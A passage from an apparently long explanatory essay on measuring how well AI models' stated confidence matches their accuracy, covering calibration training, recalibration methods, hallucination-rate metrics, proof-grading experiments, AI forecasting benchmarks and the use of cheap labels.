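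Damani and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with confidence. They then evaluated the model on new questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

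| Training | Calibration error, familiar | Brier score, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | Brier score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the model trained with the combined reward was almost as accurate as the model rewarded only for correctness (62.1% against 63.0%). The correctness-only model's Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, matching its 37% error rate, as they would if it gave every answer 100% confidence.

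Calibration improved on unfamiliar questions, but the error was still 0.21, meaning that the stated probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average, seven times as much as on familiar questions. Training on mathematics instead gave a Brier score of 0.28 on unfamiliar tasks, worse than always answering 50%. First giving the model 500 written examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty lowered this score to 0.24, but the model's accuracy on those tasks fell below its level before any training.

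Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty helps much less than rewarding it for calibration. When Damani and colleagues gave a model rewarded only for correctness the same instructions for analysing its doubts as the model rewarded for calibration, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. But rewarding calibration requires checked answers, and if each took five hours to check, 20,000 of them would take one person 50 years of full-time work.

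### Repairing the numbers afterwards

Recalibrating a model takes less computation than retraining it. Two of the three common methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when the probability p is 50% and grow in magnitude without limit as p approaches 0% or 100%.

Temperature scaling divides a prediction's log-odds by a number T. If T is 2.5, a probability of 90% becomes 71%, 99% becomes 86% and 50% stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that the single value T = 2.5 largely corrected a post-trained model's calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that temperature scaling couldn't correct.

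Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also lower every probability for a model that rates too many claims as likely to be true. Isotonic regression assumes only that answers with a higher stated probability are at least as likely to be right. Suppose a model was right on 7 of 10 answers given 60%, 6 of 10 given 80% and 9 of 10 given 95%. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 65% to both. It assigns 90% to the last group. Because isotonic regression assumes so little, it is unreliable with few labels. If all ten answers in the top group had been right, it would assign them 100%.

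These formulas can't help much if a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the correctness-only model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar questions. The best possible recalibration would replace its constant 100% with 63% and lower its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, but users still couldn't tell which answers to check. Kadavath and colleagues had warned about this kind of damage.

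A formula can also make calibration worse on new tasks. For example, raising a model's probabilities because it was underconfident on school maths problems would do harm if it was overconfident on the next task. Afrin and Shihab's experiment showed this problem, especially with Platt scaling. The separate classifier in the table above is a more elaborate form of recalibration because it also takes the question and answer as input. It nearly matched the combined reward on familiar questions but fell behind on unfamiliar ones.

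### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

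The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Correct answers don't enter the calculation, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong.

The hallucination rate therefore doesn't measure calibration. Imagine a model that is 80% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, answers them all and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the other 20 questions wrongly instead of refusing them. A model that refuses every question is useless but has a rate of 0%.

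A low rate doesn't even guarantee that a given answer is more likely to be right. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gives six wrong answers and declines four. Its rate is 60%, but only 6% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another gets 40 right, gives six wrong answers and declines 54. Its rate is 10%, but 13% of its answers are wrong. To measure calibration, the test would have to collect a stated probability with each answer.

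### Reports, agents and long proofs

Small errors in confidence compound over a long piece of work. If each of 300 claims in a report has a 99% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the report has a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. An AI agent that works through 20 steps and never recovers from an error will succeed 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, but 19% of the time if each step is 92% reliable. Most question-answering tests cannot detect the difference of three percentage points per step that nearly halves the agent's chance of success.

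Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so these figures may be too pessimistic. But their success then depends on how well they judge their own work, which a quiz with single answers hardly tests. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives some evidence from a team of AI agents that prove theorems by building up smaller results. In one version, the agents reviewed their own results and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. The researchers didn't choose the 206 at random, and the second reviewer could also be wrong. Still, its objections led them to withdraw one of this version's seven apparent solutions.

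Even measuring calibration is difficult for long reports. Huang and colleagues found that checking a single claim can take a specialist hours. A model would also have to state a separate probability for each claim, since the probability that the whole report is correct would almost always be close to zero.

In one way, calibration is easier to test in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not. But announced successes don't show how well a system's confidence predicts its success. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that developers publicize the problems their systems solve and rarely say how many they tried. A calibration test needs every attempt, including failures, and the probability of success the system gave for each.

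OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results on October 6, 2026 is an exception, since the number of attempts is known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and that the company released results on 372. By October 10, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The small number of withdrawals suggests that a developer can select reliable results from many more attempts. But part of this reliability comes from software rather than the model's own confidence, as 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. No equivalent check exists for political claims or most scientific papers.

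### The First Proof experiment

Where no such software check exists, experts can grade the answers instead. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that research proofs, unlike short-answer mathematics, are hard to grade without expert review. AI graders are an imperfect replacement. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation and found that the two differed systematically on university-level proofs.

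First Proof, a non-profit project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not yet published. First Proof (2026) reports that it gave ten problems to five systems in early October, with 24 hours for each system and no human help. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the anonymous solutions. A submission could score from −1 to 1, and submitting nothing scored 0. The organizers introduced negative scores in this round to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

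Four of the systems were harnesses, software that calls one or more models many times and checks their output. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists the number of correct solutions (those scoring at least 0.5) and the problems that Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) marks missing submissions only for Siege, so the other four systems evidently submitted something for every problem.

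| System | Main model | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Systems mostly did not abstain when they should have. Of the 45 submissions, 22 were not correct, and only one system withheld any solutions. The clearest failure was Humanize, which used a model with publicly available weights. Reviewers found major errors in all ten of its solutions, so it would have done better to submit nothing.

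Submitting everything was not always a mistake. If a correct solution scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, submitting would pay whenever the chance of success was above 50%. A system that gave itself a 70% chance on every problem would be right to submit all ten, and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Such a system could be perfectly calibrated, but it would have no idea which three would fail. MerLean was right on only 40%, so under this simplified scoring it lost points overall and would have gained by withholding its weakest proofs. (The actual scores were often fractions, so some incorrect submissions may have cost little or nothing.)

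Siege is harder to judge. Three of its five submissions were correct. Between them, other systems solved all ten problems, so AI could solve the five that Siege declined. But nobody graded the proofs Siege might have submitted for those five, so it may have avoided five errors or withheld five correct solutions. This is the selective labels problem from the section on checked answers, and here the system being tested determines which answers get a label.

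A system's design can also prevent it from abstaining, however unsure its model is. The olympiad system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* checks its proofs 64 times, but if none passes after eight rounds, it returns the highest-ranked one. That makes sense in a competition that doesn't penalize wrong answers. In First Proof's previous round, which had no negative scores, only one of 40 possible submissions was missing, and two other systems had flawlessly solved the problem left unanswered.

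### How far short answers predict long work

The evidence so far suggests that a model's good calibration on short questions is a weak sign of good calibration on work that takes a lot of effort to check. Most of this evidence is indirect, because the First Proof results include decisions to submit but no stated probabilities.

Calibration carried over only partly, even between short-answer tasks. In both experiments by Damani and colleagues, the separate classifier matched or nearly matched the combined reward on familiar questions but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar questions would therefore not have shown which method was safer. The correctness-only model was badly overconfident on both kinds of question. This suggests that a bad result on short questions deserves more weight than a good one, although the evidence comes from one small, now old model.

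The tests from autumn 2026 give another reason for caution. On AA-Omniscience, the OpenAI and Anthropic models guessed at fairly similar rates, 59% and 50%. On First Proof, OpenAI's model submitted an answer to every problem, while Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined half of them. The comparison is rough, because the OpenAI models were different versions and the decisions to decline may have come from the harness rather than from Claude. But someone who knew only the AA-Omniscience results would not have predicted such a large difference.

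Short-answer tests remain useful for finding models whose stated confidence doesn't distinguish their good answers from their bad ones, and for choosing how to ask for a probability. They can't show how confident a model should be on a new kind of work, because that depends on how often the model succeeds at it. Forecasting questions have the same limitation to a lesser degree, because they require research but still end in a short answer.

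First Proof could measure calibration directly if it asked each system for a probability with every proof, but a clear result would take a long time. If a system always stated 90% and was right on seven of ten problems, that would not be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Reaching the 69 checks needed to tell 90% from 80% would take seven rounds. The next round is in January 2027, three months after the previous one. At that pace, the seventh round would come about a year and a half after the first. By then, the model tested in the first round would probably be out of date.

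## Short-term forecasting questions as a substitute

Predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter is more like making a slow judgment than answering a trivia question is. Nobody knows the answer yet, so people and language models can't recall it, but reading about past sales and recent news should improve their estimates. The answer comes out within weeks or months and takes minutes to check. Forecasting therefore also tests whether people's confidence grows faster than their accuracy as they do research.

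### Which questions make it into a tournament

Organizers of forecasting tournaments need questions that will have clear answers soon. Writing them is hard even for professionals. The forecasting site Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament for AI systems in early 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* puts the site's usual annulment rate at about 8%. A question about Romney's claim could easily have been annulled too, unless its writer had specified whether to adjust for inflation.

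In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) describes handling vague questions by forecasting what a named judge will conclude. One Metaculus question asked whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, with three physicists to settle any disagreement. Such a forecast is a prediction of a slow judgment, like those Ought wanted, but Muehlhauser notes that getting the judgment is often too expensive.

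Tournament questions also need enough public interest for someone to write them or bet on them, so they can't cover whether most scientific papers are sound. And they tend to resolve in favour of the status quo. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No, about the usual share on Metaculus. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is good for these questions but doesn't help in judging whether a claim about past spending is true.

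### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and automatically generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures such as stock prices and economic statistics. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

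In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Now a system from Cassi AI also ranked above their median forecast on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

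Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the humans' forecasts. If the bots gave a probability of b to what happened and the humans gave it h, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(b/h).

A negative score means that the humans did better. The last column of the table translates each average into probabilities.

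| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where humans gave 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 79.8% |

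*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score and a two-sided p-value of 0.935, from which the score's interval was calculated. The p-value of 0.247 that Metaculus gave for spring is one-sided, and its two-sided equivalent is about 0.49. Neither tournament shows a real difference between humans and bots, and the improvement from spring to summer could also be due to chance. Even if the spring gap of 1.25 points were real, the interval would exclude zero only with about 830 questions, rather than 99.

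Individual humans still did well. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. They had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. In a separate Metaculus competition open to the public, bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the leading bots.)

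### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, rejects the claim of parity. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch points out that the superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from 2024 and that newer AI systems answered completely different questions. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to adjust for the difference, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work.

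Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but comparing forecasts on the same questions is clearly better. FutureEval does this and finds a gap too small to measure. This result doesn't settle the dispute about superforecasters in particular, because Metaculus chooses its professionals by its own criteria.

A second objection, which matters more for slow judgments, is that a system can be well calibrated on market questions by copying a well-calibrated price. There is no market price to copy for a claim like Romney's. On ForecastBench's market questions, an AI system can see the current price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of more than 400,000 market forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than copying the price. After correction for the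 number of tests, none was significantly more accurate.

### Calibration is harder to find than accuracy

The ForecastBench ranking and the FutureEval score each combine calibration and discrimination into one number. A bot team could match the humans through better discrimination while still being overconfident. Measuring calibration separately takes more questions than these comparisons have. Humans and bots shared only 63 yes/no questions in spring, fewer than the 69 checks needed to tell 90% from 80% at a single probability level.

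Older bots were clearly miscalibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions from two tournaments in early 2025. This implies that their probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016). The synthesis also describes an AI system that scored 0.0999 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. Recalibration lowered the system's score to 0.0934, which was better than the crowd's, but the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated.

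Large crowds seem to be better calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the probabilities were systematically too high or too low. An average over a million questions, many of them routine, can hide such errors.

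### How tests on past events go wrong

Waiting for answers slows development, so many researchers use backtesting, which means testing AI systems on past events while trying to hide the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that several claims of superforecaster-level AI rest on backtests that may have leaked answers. It cites several critiques, including *Pitfalls in evaluating language model forecasters* by Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025).

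Leaks can come from the model's training data, which can include information from after the cutoff its developer states. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In one study that the synthesis cites, this left a 52% gap in Brier scores. Leaks can also come from search engines, because an article with an early date may have been updated after the event.

Even a low rate of leakage can matter. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a system reads 30 results per question and leaks are spread at random, 39% of questions will have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on the same questions, which would make the share smaller. In its backtest, AIA Forecaster beat the superforecasters' median by 0.003, scoring 0.108 against 0.111. A few leaked answers could easily account for that difference.

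Leaks can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a system is right only 70% of the time when it states 80% confidence. In a backtest, it finds leaked answers to a third of these questions and gets them all right, but still states 80%. Its overall success rate is then two-thirds of 70% plus one-third of 100%, which is 80%. It looks perfectly calibrated in the backtest but is still overconfident about events that haven't happened yet.

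The choice of past questions can skew the results even without leaks. Suppose that in 2024 someone writes 100 questions about whether certain events will happen by 2040, and that 20 of the events eventually will. By 2026, five have happened and the other 95 questions are unresolved. A backtest that uses only resolved questions will contain those five, all with the answer Yes. A forecaster who correctly gave 20% to all 100 questions will get a poor Brier score of 0.64, and one who always says 100% will get a perfect score. This is another case of selective labels. Restricting the test to questions that were due by 2026 avoids the problem but also removes the long-range questions.

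A backtest over a short period can also mislead because many answers may depend on one event. Dozens of questions from late 2024 might depend on who won the US presidential election, so a system that happened to favour the winner would look skilled on all of them. Live questions avoid leaks, but nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* points out that the available information keeps changing, which makes it hard to work out why a forecast failed.

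### Conditional forecasts

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose a certain policy. For this they need a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Conditional forecasts are harder to check because the condition may never occur. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, a researcher needs about 690 questions to get 69 answers.

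Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, in tests about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although by then it had roughly caught up on ordinary ones.

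To get more answers, the institute turned to simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization, in which civilizations compete for land and technology. They let the computer play eight games to turn 60 and described each one in a written report. Then they replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 50% is about 20 points too high. In the real world there would be only one outcome, so detecting an error of that size would take dozens of similar questions.

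For conditional questions, a model first gave the probability of an event. It then learned a true fact about what happened after turn 60 and gave a new probability. The researchers took the replays in which that fact was also true and compared the new probability with the share of them in which the event happened. The table shows the average squared difference.

| Forecast after learning the fact | Squared error |
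|---|---|
| Average of 24 models | 0.119 |
| Average from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability without the fact | 0.015 |

When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the adjustments were too large or too small, so on average the fact didn't improve their forecasts.

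The last row shows that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities for each game but ignored the new fact would have been off by only 0.015. Most of the models' error was therefore present before they received that fact, so conditional reasoning wasn't their main problem. They had little information about how these games develop, while the averages from other games contained it. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting available. The experiment shows how to measure conditional forecasting, but it provides little evidence of how good the best systems are at it.

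### Causal forecasts

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Alexander's example is whether the economy is more likely to be bad after the Democrats win an election. If they are the opposition, a bad economy may have helped them win, so a link between their win and a bad economy wouldn't show that the win caused it.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election. If it is bad, the Democrats win 75% of the time, and if it is good, 25%. A bad economy has an 80% chance of being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad, whoever wins. Then the chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is

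0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%,

compared with 35% after a Republican win. Both conditional forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the winner makes no difference to the economy. Anyone who used them to decide how to vote would be misled.

One remedy is to ask separately about elections held in good and bad economies. The apparent effect then vanishes, since the probabilities are 80% and 20% for both parties. Ten such background factors, each with two possible values, would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but not for an AI. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters, much as subgroup calibration fails if nobody lists the right subgroup. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies showing how well it works.

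Simulations make causal forecasts checkable because a researcher can replay a saved game with one thing changed. In June, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) proposed doing this in the game Freeciv. By November, the institute's causal test instead used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Models forecast how many people would be infected if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of them were vaccinated. All 23 models with enough answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. In forecasts for the epidemic without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic formula that used the figures in the report.

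These simulated questions are also proxies. Alexander suggests that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. Nobody can test this fully, because we never observe what would have happened in the real world under the other choice.

### Fast growth that might stop

A yes/no question can also hide how wrong a forecast is. Suppose the question is whether an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, and two models both assign a probability of 90%. The first predicts at most 2,000 cases and the second up to two million. If the epidemic stops at 900, both get a Brier score of 0.81, although the second forecast would have led to a far worse decision about hospital beds.

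Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this in *Is Capability a Liability?* by asking models for ranges as well as yes/no probabilities. In Freeciv, more capable models gave better ranges for the near future but worse ones for the distant future. The correlation between general capability and the quality of the ranges fell from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest. On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models did better. They found the same reversal in ranges for real measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, where the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

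More capable models were better at detecting rapid growth, but they also extrapolated it too far. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Its output mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. In a control experiment with steady growth followed by a crash, more capable models did not do worse, so the problem seems to come from accelerating growth that might stop.

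The direction of the error isn't consistent, however. In the November Freeciv test, the average model's ranges were too low at long horizons. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a calibrated forecaster. This doesn't strictly conflict with the May study, which compared stronger models with weaker ones, while the November figure compares the average model with actual outcomes. But raising the upper limits would help in the November test and worsen the errors in the May study, so a correction fitted to one set of forecasts can make another set worse, even within the same game.

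### Forecasts that take decades to check

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were about events only one to six months away. Muehlhauser tried to study forecasts of ten years or more, but found most too poorly recorded to learn from. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them conflicted or no longer existed. Few gave probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration.

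The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts. It measured calibration and discrimination separately, but by 2005 most of its results were for forecasts up to five years ahead. Tetlock described accuracy as declining towards chance over five years, though Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than that description had led him to expect. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. These comparisons measure whether forecasters favoured the right answer, so they don't show whether their probabilities stayed calibrated.

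The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 partly to collect better evidence. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about near-term events and about risks as far away as 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* gives the median answers. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. The participants debated for months, with payments for persuading others, but few changed their minds. (The institute also rewarded them for predicting one another's answers, one of the methods for questions that may never get an answer.)

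Estimates of such small probabilities can depend heavily on how people are asked for them. In the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on near-term forecasts, so neither group's record was clearly better in a way that would justify trusting its long-range forecasts more. Individuals' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk.

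The near-term results don't favour either side, though even that is uncertain with 38 questions, because a noisy measure of skill would weaken any correlation. The results also don't show whether short-term skill is useful over longer periods, because nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Why AI progress is a special case

Four of the same 38 questions concerned AI. The groups differed greatly on these, though all of them underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

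| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters continued to make this kind of error. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven famous mathematical problems. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Whether this counts as AI solving the problem depends on the wording of the question, but the advance was clearly much bigger than the forecasters expected.

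One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were miscalibrated, because events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in 20. But it is still evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that forecasters badly underestimate AI, so that events they give 5% actually happen half the time. Otherwise, they are calibrated. After one such event, the probability that they underestimate AI rises to

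(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%.

After a second, independent miss, it would be 92%.

This calculation assumes that nobody picked the question because the forecast failed. If 20 independent events each have a true chance of 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and people will write about that one. Alexander links to a long list of AI forecasts that turned out too low, but to work out how often forecasters were right, one would need every forecast they made, not just the failures.

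The tournament's AI questions are better evidence because the institute chose them in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. All four depended on the same general progress in language models, though, so the forecasts were closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. But however strongly the outcomes were correlated, the superforecasters' probability for all four could not have exceeded the 2.3% they gave to the olympiad result.

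Repeated misses in one direction also suggest how to correct the error. If forecasters had been too high about as often as too low, the remedy would be to give less extreme probabilities. But they repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to expect faster progress next time. That correction shouldn't extend to technology in general, because the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

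Forecasters who practice on ordinary questions may learn habits that make their AI forecasts worse. Across the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that always predicted no change. A forecaster who learned from this to trust the status quo would do well on most short-term questions but badly on questions about AI progress. Adding a fixed upward correction to AI forecasts would lead to overestimates if progress slows, and past errors don't show when that might happen.

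## Using cheap judgments in place of expensive ones

Trivia and short-term forecasts make answers easy to get by replacing the target questions with easier ones. Another approach keeps the target questions and accepts less careful answers to most of them. Checking one claim like Romney's can take five hours. In that time, a person could judge 600 claims at 30 seconds each.

In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described this as a ladder of labels. The bottom rung has many cheap labels, each higher rung has fewer and more expensive ones, and the task is to predict the label at the top. A profile by the Future of Life Institute gives Christiano's wider aim as measuring how well machines do what people want, even once the machines surpass human intelligence. For political claims, 1,000 hours of work might buy any one of these:

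| Label | Time for each | Number in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | 30 seconds | 120,000 |
| Judgment after a quick search | 8 minutes | 7,500 |
| Fact-checker's verdict | 5 hours | 200 |

Evans and colleagues argued that a fixed budget may be better spent on a mix of fast and slow judgments than on slow judgments alone. Some fast judgments take almost no extra work to collect, because websites already record what people click, like and share. The problem resembles semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, except that here the other examples have less reliable labels.

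Researchers can use an easily obtained label as a noisy answer, as extra information for a model, or as a rough estimate that they correct with a few trusted labels.

### Quick judgments as noisy answers

The simplest method is to train a model on quick judgments as if they were correct. This does little harm if the errors are random. Suppose quick raters get 20% of claims wrong, whatever the claim. If a claim has probability p of being true, the chance that a rater calls it true is

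0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A model that learns to predict these ratings will give 74% to claims with a 90% chance of being true, and 26% to claims with a 10% chance. Its probabilities are too close to 50%, but they rank the claims correctly, so recalibration with a few trusted labels can fix them.

Rating errors do more damage when they depend on the kind of claim. Suppose two kinds of claim sound equally plausible, and quick raters call 90% of each kind true, but only 30% of the second kind are true, compared with 90% of the first. The model will give 90% to both. If the two kinds are equally common, recalibration will lower both to 60%, which is calibrated overall but doesn't separate the kinds. More quick ratings won't help, because the raters call both kinds true equally often.

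### Quick judgments as extra information

A safer method is to train the model to predict the trusted label and use quick judgments as evidence about that label. If people will also make quick judgments when the model is in use, the model can take them as input. If quick judgments exist only for the training examples, they can still influence what the model learns. Researchers call this second approach learning from privileged information.

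In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) used human forecasts in this way. They trained a small language model to adjust another model's forecasts, using 7,824 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The small model learned from each question's outcome and the spread of human forecasts on it.

The spread of human forecasts contains information that a single outcome doesn't. Two forecasters may both put an event's probability at 60%, one give or take 7 percentage points and the other give or take 20. They would get the same score whatever happened. If the human forecasts cluster tightly around 60%, that is evidence for the narrower range.

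Dai and colleagues found that adding human forecasts consistently improved discrimination compared with training on outcomes alone. But they knew the outcome of every training question, so the experiment doesn't show how much human forecasts help when few outcomes are known. Forecasts on these sites are also much better than most quick judgments. For Polymarket, the spread came from changes in the market price over time, which can reflect news as well as disagreement.

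### Correcting a cheap average with a few checks

When people want only an average, such as the share of a politician's claims that are true, a few trusted labels can correct the average of many quick ratings, even if the ratings are badly biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version of this method. Survey statisticians had already used closely related methods for decades.

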